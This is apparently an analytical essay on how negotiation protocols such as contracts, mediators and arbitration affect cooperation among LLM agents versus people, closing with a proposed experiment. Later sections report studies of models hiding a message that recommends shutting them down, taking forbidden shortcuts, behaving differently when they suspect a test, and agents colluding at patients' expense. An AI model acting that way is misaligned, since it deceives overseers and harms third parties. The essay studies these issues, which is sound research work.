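| Repetition with the same partners | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, players' own histories | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
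| Reputation, earlier partners' histories too | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Delegated mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

With no mechanism, almost every model defected almost all the time, whether or not it reasoned first. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, often cooperated. Contracts had the best average, mainly because they worked much better than the alternatives in the public goods game. In the trust game, meeting the same partner again worked best. A hospital and an agency that expect to exchange data for years may therefore need a less elaborate mechanism than two strangers making a single deal.

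### Why equal mechanisms gave unequal results

Tewolde and colleagues proved that every mechanism in the table can support full cooperation as an equilibrium, meaning that no player would gain by changing only its own behaviour. For repetition and reputation, this requires that another round be likely enough. Universal defection remains an equilibrium too, so the proof does not guarantee that the players will cooperate. The mechanisms also differ in how much each player has to assume about the others.

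A good contract requires the fewest assumptions about how other agents will behave, because once everyone has signed it, cooperation can be the best choice even if the others act foolishly. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other players did. One well-designed proposal was often enough for the whole group, because the models could recognise it and vote for it.

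Mediators failed more often because the weaker models didn't use them consistently. GPT-4o's average score with a mediator was 0.24, compared with more than 0.85 for Claude and both versions of Gemini. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was the best choice but still picked its action partly at random to "stay unpredictable". If the rule in the public goods game is to cooperate only when all three players delegate, it fails when one of them stays out.

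Repetition's ability to sustain cooperation depends on a good start. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3 often defected in the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, which gave their partners a reason to retaliate. The same problem arose with reputation, and the models also used other players' records badly. They cooperated less with a player that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record. They mentioned uncertainty about the others' intentions in 58 per cent of their explanations.

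Giving the models the histories of earlier partners lowered the average from 0.32 to 0.23, even though the histories should have helped them distinguish punishment from cheating. In further prisoner's dilemma tests, reputation tended to work better when models received fewer past rounds. The models may have used long, nested records poorly.

A summary may be more useful to agents than a full record. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) let agents gossip in ordinary language and found that this consistently improved cooperation and helped the agents identify and shut out defectors. Gossip gives the next partner a judgement, whereas *CoopEval* left each model to form one from a list of moves. However, the two studies used different set-ups. An agent can also lie about a rival, so if hospitals shared comments about the agency, the agency would need a chance to reply.

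### Selection for high payoffs

Organisations will tend to replace agents that perform badly, so Tewolde and colleagues also calculated what would happen if successful models became more common. They started with equal shares of the six models. In each of 1,000 steps, models with above-average payoffs gained share and the others lost it.

With no mechanism, selection lowered the average payoff from 0.07 to 0.02 as the more cooperative models disappeared. The average rose to 0.99 with repetition and to almost 1 with mediators and contracts. Under these mechanisms, models that defected or failed to delegate earned less, so they became rare. The researchers could not do this calculation for reputation because partners changed every round.

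This calculation only changed how much weight each model's recorded games received, and no model learned from it. The results suggest that these mechanisms reward competent agents, and that a market might eventually settle on cooperation. But the hospital has to deal with whatever agent the agency uses today, so the averages before selection are the better guide for it.

### Arbitration as a backstop

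People who can't agree often turn to an arbitrator, who hears both sides and imposes a decision. The parties can't use a rule to work out the result in advance, as they can with a delegated mediator. But the prospect of arbitration can change how they behave beforehand.

McGillicuddy, Welton and Pruitt (1987), in *Third-Party Intervention*, randomly assigned disputes at a community mediation centre to three procedures that differed in what happened if mediation failed: the hearing ended, the mediator decided the case, or a newcomer who had not attended the mediation decided it. Disputants were less hostile and did more problem-solving when the mediator could decide the case than when the hearing would end. With a newcomer as arbitrator, their behaviour fell in between, and the mediators were less involved.

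People may behave better in front of someone who could soon rule on their case, or they may fear losing control of the outcome. Combining the two roles also has a drawback, because a party that could accept less may not admit it in a private meeting with someone who might later impose that outcome. A separate arbitrator would let the hospital's agent speak more freely, but behaviour would probably improve less.

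Bargaining experiments give more reason for caution. Suppose the hospital and the agency each demand $60,000 of the $100,000 grant for the data link, and both expect an arbitrator to split the difference. The hospital would get $50,000. If it raised its demand to $90,000, it would get $65,000, midway between that demand and the $40,000 the agency is offering. Any concession before arbitration reduces the award to the side that makes it, so both sides hold out, which economists call the chilling effect.

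Final-offer arbitration is supposed to discourage extreme demands. The arbitrator must choose one side's last offer unchanged, so a side that demands too much will probably lose to a more reasonable opponent. *The Impact of Compulsory Arbitration on Bargaining Behavior* (Kritikos, 2005) compared ordinary bargaining with final-offer arbitration and with conventional arbitration, in which the arbitrator can impose any division. People served as the arbitrators. About 10 per cent of negotiations failed without arbitration, compared with a third under conventional arbitration. Under final-offer arbitration, the failure rate was only slightly higher than without arbitration, and the share of equal splits roughly doubled to 80 per cent.

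Players who failed to agree got nothing if there was no arbitrator, but had a settlement imposed on them if there was one, so more failures don't necessarily mean a worse outcome. The additional equal splits may not reflect what each side needed, because players seem to have proposed what they thought the arbitrator would find fair.

Dickinson's review of laboratory studies, *Alternative dispute resolution* (2014), is less favourable to final-offer arbitration, which led to fewer voluntary settlements than conventional arbitration. Kritikos had already questioned earlier experiments because their arbitrators were computers that drew decisions at random, so no demand could influence the decisions. Disputes still became more common, which suggests that arbitration can discourage agreement even without splitting the difference. One likely reason is overconfidence, because if the hospital and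 the agency each expect to win, neither has much reason to settle. In an experiment by Bigoness, too, pairs who bargained without a third party settled more contracts than pairs who faced mediation or arbitration.

Dickinson recommends adding a non-binding stage before the binding one. In laboratory tests, a recommendation from a neutral party brought the two sides' demands closer and reduced disputes, even when the arbitrator later ignored it. This is compatible with the results from the community mediation centre, where every dispute began with mediation.

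There seem to be no comparable experiments with LLM agents. An LLM arbitrator could be as easy to influence as a person, but software can hide the parties' last offers from it and show it only their sealed statements and the facts, so that inflated demands would gain nothing. The arbitrator shouldn't have the power to impose a compromise on an issue of principle such as consent.

### Who enforces the deal and who writes it

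In *CoopEval*, the software collected every payment and carried out every mediator's decision. Outside an experiment, the agency could refuse to pay for its breach, so the contract would need a court to enforce it or a deposit held by a third party. A delegated mediator would need control of the hospital's data feed and the agency's storage. Even then, it might not notice a copy the agency had already made elsewhere.

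*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) shows how much enforcement can matter. Two copies of a model crossed a board of coloured squares, and each often needed the other to pay chips for some of its moves. When the players could only promise to pay, they failed to make 32 per cent of the promised payments, averaged over six models. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for a small Qwen model. Not every failure was deliberate, because some players had run out of the right chips. When software enforced a contract listing the squares each side would pay for, the players' joint score rose from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum.

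Contracts in ordinary language did much worse than the software-enforced list. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 79 per cent of games with the list, 61 per cent with no contract and 46 per cent when another model interpreted the players' conversation as their contract. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, but players with the conversational kind made fewer additional trades, often explaining that the contract had already dealt with the matter. The hospital and the agency should therefore record exactly what their deal covers and what it leaves open.

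Automatic penalties can also punish honest mistakes. In the catering experiment, many suppliers' breaches were not clearly deliberate, and in the board game, a player that lacked the chips to fulfil an enforced contract lost all its points. If a flood closed the hospital's laboratory for a day, the laboratory would incur the same fixed penalty as if it had cheated. A better contract would list acceptable reasons for delay and give someone the authority to check them.

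Whoever writes the contract can also take most of the benefit. In *CoopEval*'s public goods game, the average payoff with contracts was 1.44 points, close to the maximum average of 1.5. But Claude averaged only 0.85, less than the 1 point each player would get if everyone defected, while Qwen3 averaged 1.78. Claude's scores varied widely between runs, so a few bad contracts could explain much of the gap. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as "overly nice" in some of these games.

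The form of the contract affects this too. On boards where only one player needed help, Wyse and colleagues found that contracts about squares raised the weaker player's score by 68 per cent without significantly changing the stronger player's. When contracts transferred points instead, 39 per cent of these boards ended with deals in which only one player was promised any points. If the agency could manage without the hospital's data, the hospital would probably do better negotiating over specific duties than over money.

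### Payments and points in a value conflict

A contract depends on measuring one side's loss and the other side's payment in the same units. In *CoopEval* every player could read the payoffs and calculate what would deter cheating, but the hospital doesn't know how much the agency would gain by keeping its data. In the example above, if that gain were 2 points instead of 1, a payment of 1.5 would no longer deter the agency. If the hospital thinks consent is not for sale, compensation for breaking the rule may look like a price for breaking it.

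Delegation suits this kind of dispute better because it makes one side's action depend on the other's without any payment. A program could release a record only after the patient has consented and the agency has accepted automatic deletion. But the program can only enforce limits that both sides have already accepted, so delegation can't settle a disagreement about whether consent is necessary.

Tewolde and colleagues also told every model to maximise its own points. Their results show that self-interested agents can cooperate under suitable rules, which is reassuring if the hospital doesn't trust the agency's motives. The results don't cover agents instructed to defend a principle even when that loses them points. Such an agent might refuse a contract that would earn it points, and *CoopEval*'s scale would count that as a failure to cooperate.

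Finally, the scores measured only the players' own results. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation between agents can become collusion at other people's expense. For example, the hospital and the agency could both benefit from a perfectly enforced contract to share records without the consent of the patients, who would have no vote on it.

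## Comparing the size of protocol effects in machines and in people

To judge whether protocols affect LLM agents as much as they affect people, we need to put the results on a common scale, because the experiments measured outcomes ranging from simulated wars to bargaining points.

### A common scale

Percentage points are easy to read but can mislead near 0 or 100 per cent. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Propensity Inference* that a rise from 1 to 5 per cent and a rise from 50 to 54 per cent are both four points, though the first is a much bigger relative change. They prefer to compare odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. In Chupilkin's game, the public message log lowered the share of games ending in war from 65 to 42.5 per cent. The odds of war fell from 1.86 (65/35) to 0.74 (42.5/57.5). Dividing the new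 odds by the old gives an odds ratio of 0.40.

Experiments on people often report effects in standard deviations. Multiplying the natural logarithm of an odds ratio by 0.55 roughly converts it to this scale, which gives −0.51 for the message log. The conversion assumes that a smoothly varying tendency lies behind each yes-or-no outcome, which may not be true of language models.

In the table, a plus sign means the outcome became more common or larger. The ranges are 95 per cent intervals, and a dash marks a value that cannot be calculated from the published averages alone.

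| Study and participants | Protocol change | Outcome | Difference | Standard deviations | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chupilkin, four models | Third agent | Games ending in war | +16 points | +0.47 | +7 to +26 points |
| Chupilkin, four models | Announced last period | Games ending in war | +35 points | — | +26 to +44 points |
| Chupilkin, four models | Public message log | Games ending in war | −22.5 points | −0.51 | −34 to −11 points |
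| Sehgal and colleagues, GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Remaining time shown | Deals reached | +28 points | +1.35 | +23 to +34 points |
| Sachdeva and van Nuenen, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | Claude speaks first, not GPT-4.1 | Agreement in round one | About +50 points | About +1.4 | Each debate run once |
| Albayaydh and Zhao, Llama 4 Scout | Fixed offer format | Share of best joint score | +7 points | +0.92 | +3 to +12 points |
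| Tewolde and colleagues, six models | Contracts | Payoff, where 1 is full cooperation | +0.73 | — | ±0.02 without contracts, ±0.04 with |
| Payne, GPT-5.2 | Deadline | Median peak on a ladder up to 1,000 | +725 | — | **Not randomised**, few games |
| Hale and Gratch, people against a GPT-4o buyer | AI mediator | Impasse | −7 points | −0.15 | −25 to +11 points |
| Hale and Gratch, people against a GPT-4o buyer | Novice human mediator | Impasse | +4 points | +0.08 | −15 to +22 points |
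| Balliet's meta-analysis, people | Written discussion | Cooperation | — | +0.46 | Many experiments combined |
| Turkish students | 90 seconds, not ten minutes | Failure to agree | +27 points | +1.25 | — |
| Kritikos, people | Conventional arbitration, not none | Failure to agree | About +23 points | About +0.8 | — |
| Welton and colleagues, people in real disputes | Private meeting, not joint | Disputants' statements with a new proposal | +2.4 points | — | **Not randomised** |

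The effect sizes for people and models overlap, so the table gives no reason to think that protocols affect one much more than the other. It also can't show that they affect both equally, because hardly any two rows test the same change.

Balliet's result for written discussion and Chupilkin's result for the message log are the closest in size, at about half a standard deviation each. This may be a coincidence, because the people had read one another's messages, while the drop in wars between the models came before any agent had read one. The two time-limit results are also close in size, though one experiment showed models a clock and the other gave people less time.

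### Protocol, model and their interaction

In Chupilkin's game, the average war rate ranged from 42.5 to 100 per cent across the four protocols, a span of 57.5 points, and from 32.5 to 96.3 per cent across the four models, a span of about 64 points. The choice of model therefore seems to matter slightly more than the choice of protocol.

This ranking depends on Claude Sonnet, which is unusually peaceful. Without it, the protocol averages span 43 points and the model averages span 21, so protocol appears to matter twice as much as model. Neither comparison gives a general answer, because the result depends on how much the chosen models differ from each other and how much the chosen protocols do.

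The protocol and the model also interact, meaning that the same protocol change affects different models differently. Wars occurred in 72.2 per cent of all games. Sonnet's rate was 39.7 points below that average, and the rate with an announced last period was 27.8 points above it. If the two effects added up, Sonnet would have gone to war in about 60 per cent of games with an announced last period. It went to war in all of them, so the interaction accounts for the other 40 points.

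In the same calculation for all 16 combinations of model and protocol, using squared differences, the model accounts for 45 per cent of the variation in war rates, the protocol for 34 per cent and the interaction between them for 21 per cent. With 20 games per combination, chance probably explains less than a tenth of that 21 per cent.

The message log reduced wars by 45 points for GPT-5 Mini, 40 for Gemini and 5 for GPT-5. Sonnet had no wars to prevent. If the hospital's and the agency's agents both ran on GPT-5, the average reduction of 22.5 points would greatly overstate the benefit.

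Some of these differences arise because a rate can't go below 0 or above 100 per cent. GPT-5's war rate was already 95 per cent, so a third agent could add at most 5 percentage points. Comparing odds instead of rates reduces this problem, but the effects still differ between models. The message log cut the odds of war to about a ninth of their previous level for Gemini and to about half for GPT-5, although the GPT-5 figure rests on a single game.

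An average across models may not describe any of them. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's sequential debates, each earlier verdict in the same round multiplied the odds that a model would give that verdict by 9.2 for GPT-4.1, 5.2 for Gemini, 1.0 for Claude and 0.5 for DeepSeek. A designer who relied on the geometric mean, about 2.2, would expect mild conformity from every model, but GPT-4.1 and Gemini conformed strongly, Claude barely reacted and DeepSeek tended to disagree.

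The best protocol can also differ from one model to another. Contracts had the highest average score in Tewolde and colleagues' comparison, and five of the six models scored higher with contracts than with mediators. Claude scored lower, with 0.56 under contracts and 0.86 under mediators. The contract score has a margin of ±0.29, so the reversal could be due to chance, but the hospital would want to check before choosing contracts for an agent that runs on Claude.

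### Why human and machine results are hard to compare

The outcomes differ in kind. An attack in Chupilkin's game ends all further dealings, while a person who walks away from the jersey dispute loses a small bonus and may be glad to have refused a bad deal. A protocol that prevents wars between models might not help at all in disputes like the one over the jersey.

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* used novice human mediators, whereas the studies of real disputes covered trained or practising ones. It also used a GPT-4o buyer, partly because many human buyers don't show anger and Hale and Gratch wanted disputes that needed a mediator.

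In real mediations, the mediator or the parties usually choose the process, whereas an experimenter can assign it at random. Hale and Gratch randomly assigned people to be sellers or mediators, but they don't say explicitly how they divided the sellers among the three conditions.

Sample sizes also mean different things in human and machine experiments. The jersey experiment had 164 different people as sellers, while Chupilkin's 80 games under each protocol came from four models. Twenty games with GPT-5 are more like one person playing 20 times with no memory of the earlier games. More games with GPT-5 give a better estimate for that model but don't show how other models behave.

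The table's interval for the message log, from −34 to −11 points, applies to these four models. A prediction for a fifth model should treat each model's change as one observation. The average is still −22.5 points, but the interval widens to about −60 to +15. This calculation is rough because Chupilkin didn't choose the models at random and four is a very small sample. Still, it suggests that the hospital can learn little from the experiment about a model that wasn't in it.

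### How many disputes an experiment needs

The impasse rate in the jersey dispute was 54 per cent without a mediator and 47 per cent with an AI mediator. If the true rates were the same as these, how many disputes would an experiment need to have an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference? The usual formula for the number in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

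p₁ and p₂ are the two impasse rates, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between them. Substituting 0.54 and 0.47 gives 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0049, or about 800 disputes per condition.

Hale and Gratch had between 50 and 59. An experiment of that size would detect a real seven-point improvement only about 11 per cent of the time, and could reliably detect only a fall of about 25 points. Yet a seven-point improvement would be worth having, since it would mean 70 more settlements per thousand disputes.

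Detecting interactions takes even more data. An experimenter would need about 1,600 disputes per model with a mediator, and another 1,600 per model without one, to detect that the mediator lowers the impasse rate by seven points more for one model than for another. With 20 games per combination, Chupilkin can reliably detect only changes of about 40 points or more within a single model.

### Prompts, suspected tests and simulated stakes

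A large sample doesn't help if the agents are responding to something other than the protocol, such as the wording of the prompt. Chupilkin argues that there is no defined set of all possible prompts to sample from, and that small changes in wording could turn the game into a different one. That is reasonable for a test of theory, but the hospital would have to describe the rules in its own words, so an effect that depends on one wording would be of little use to it.

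Only some changes in wording affect the outcome. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen removed the section of the prompt that stated the models' goals, the models changed their verdicts as often as before. When they told the models to prioritize convincing their opponent, the models changed their verdicts less often and reached consensus much less often.

Järviniemi and colleagues measured such influences in 23 models, using 11 simulated workplaces where a model could act against people's wishes, for example by hiding a message that recommended shutting it down. They varied 12 features independently and collected more than 600,000 responses. Six features were strategic, such as a conflict between the model's goals and people's. The other six included the date, irrelevant text and direct instructions about how to behave. The two groups of features explained the models' behaviour about equally well,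 though much of the second group's influence came from the instructions.

They also warn against circular analysis. Suppose a researcher rewrites a dispute until two agents start threatening each other, then adds a mediator and sees fewer threats. The researcher may have stopped rewriting after an unusually hostile set of runs, in which case threats would probably have become rarer even without a mediator. Researchers can avoid this by finalising the scenario first and then collecting new runs with and without the mediator.

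A model may also suspect that it is in a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. They scored each model by how often it rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each commercial family, newer models scored higher. The benchmark measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, but not whether they behave differently in one.

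The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but describing what the test measured changed the results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted them in opposite directions.

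In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) told models in one added sentence that a task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which the newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the share for Fable 5.1 fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The author calls these results very tentative, but the 27-point drop for Fable 5.2 is larger than the average effect of Chupilkin's message log.

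Developers' reports don't yet show how much this matters. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) says Anthropic found internal signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. The post criticises Anthropic for giving almost no information on how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

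If suspicion of a test made agents equally polite under every protocol, the difference between protocols could still be accurate. The greater danger is that a protocol reveals what the researcher is looking for. An agent that sees a mediator join the conversation may infer that the test is about making peace and act more conciliatory. Its developer might then credit the mediator with an improvement that disappears in real use.

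Familiar games may cause a similar problem. The models in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments did best in the prisoner's dilemma, possibly because it is simple or because it appears so often in their training text. An agent that recognises the game can repeat a textbook answer, but it has no such answer to repeat in the hospital's dispute with the agency.

The stakes are also simulated. An agent's losses are numbers in a prompt, and no patient suffers if it gives up the hospital's position. People in role-plays have only slightly more to lose, and their goals can shift. When Hale and Gratch asked participants for their priorities before and after the dispute, the two rankings correlated only moderately (0.58). Some participants may have changed their minds during the dispute, or may never have cared much about the jersey.

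### An experiment to answer the question

A better experiment would give people and LLM agents the same dispute under the same rules. The dispute between the hospital and the agency could work because it is new to both groups and its four tradeable issues have a known best joint score. Patient consent would be a fifth issue. In half of the disputes, the hospital would object on principle to releasing records without consent, and in the other half it would object only because of the staff time involved.

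For each dispute, a program would choose at random between two versions of each of four rules:

| Rule | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Third party | None | An AI mediator in the shared conversation |
| Opening | The hospital speaks first | Both sides release sealed statements at once |
| Offers | Free text only | A complete offer beside the text |
| Ending | 12 turns, unannounced | 12 turns, announced |

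Together with the two reasons for objecting, this makes 32 combinations. Running 50 disputes in each would give 1,600 in total. Every dispute provides evidence about every rule, so each comparison would have 800 disputes on each side. That would be enough to detect a change of seven percentage points in the impasse rate if about half of the disputes ended in impasse.

The human part of the experiment would need 3,200 people, fewer than took part in *KODIS*. Eight models from different developers, each negotiating with a copy of itself, would add 12,800 simulated disputes. Every group would have the same AI mediator, so any difference between groups would come from the parties. The experiment could detect a gap of about ten points between a rule's effect on people and its effect on any one model.

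The researchers would write several descriptions of each rule and choose among them at random to measure the influence of wording. They would also tell some participants that the study concerns agreement, others that it concerns record-keeping, and the rest nothing about its purpose. If the mediator helped only the participants who were told that the study concerns agreement, its effect would probably not carry over to real negotiations.

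Before collecting any results, the researchers would publish their main outcome (impasse) and three others:

- **Escalation:** whether either side answered a threat with another threat, as judged by people who don't know which rules applied.
- **Points:** what each side gained on the four tradeable issues, with a stated value for walking away so that refusing a bad deal can be the right choice.
- **Fidelity:** whether the final deal broke any limit that a side had written down privately before the talks.

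They would analyse impasse with a model of this form:

log odds of impasse = baseline + effect of the rule + effect of the group + interaction of rule and group

A group here is either the human pairs or the pairs running on one model. If the interactions were small, research on human mediation would be a fairly good guide to designing protocols for LLM agents. If they were large, the hospital would have to test each rule on the models involved. The hospital can't choose the agency's model, so a follow-up should also pair different models with each other.
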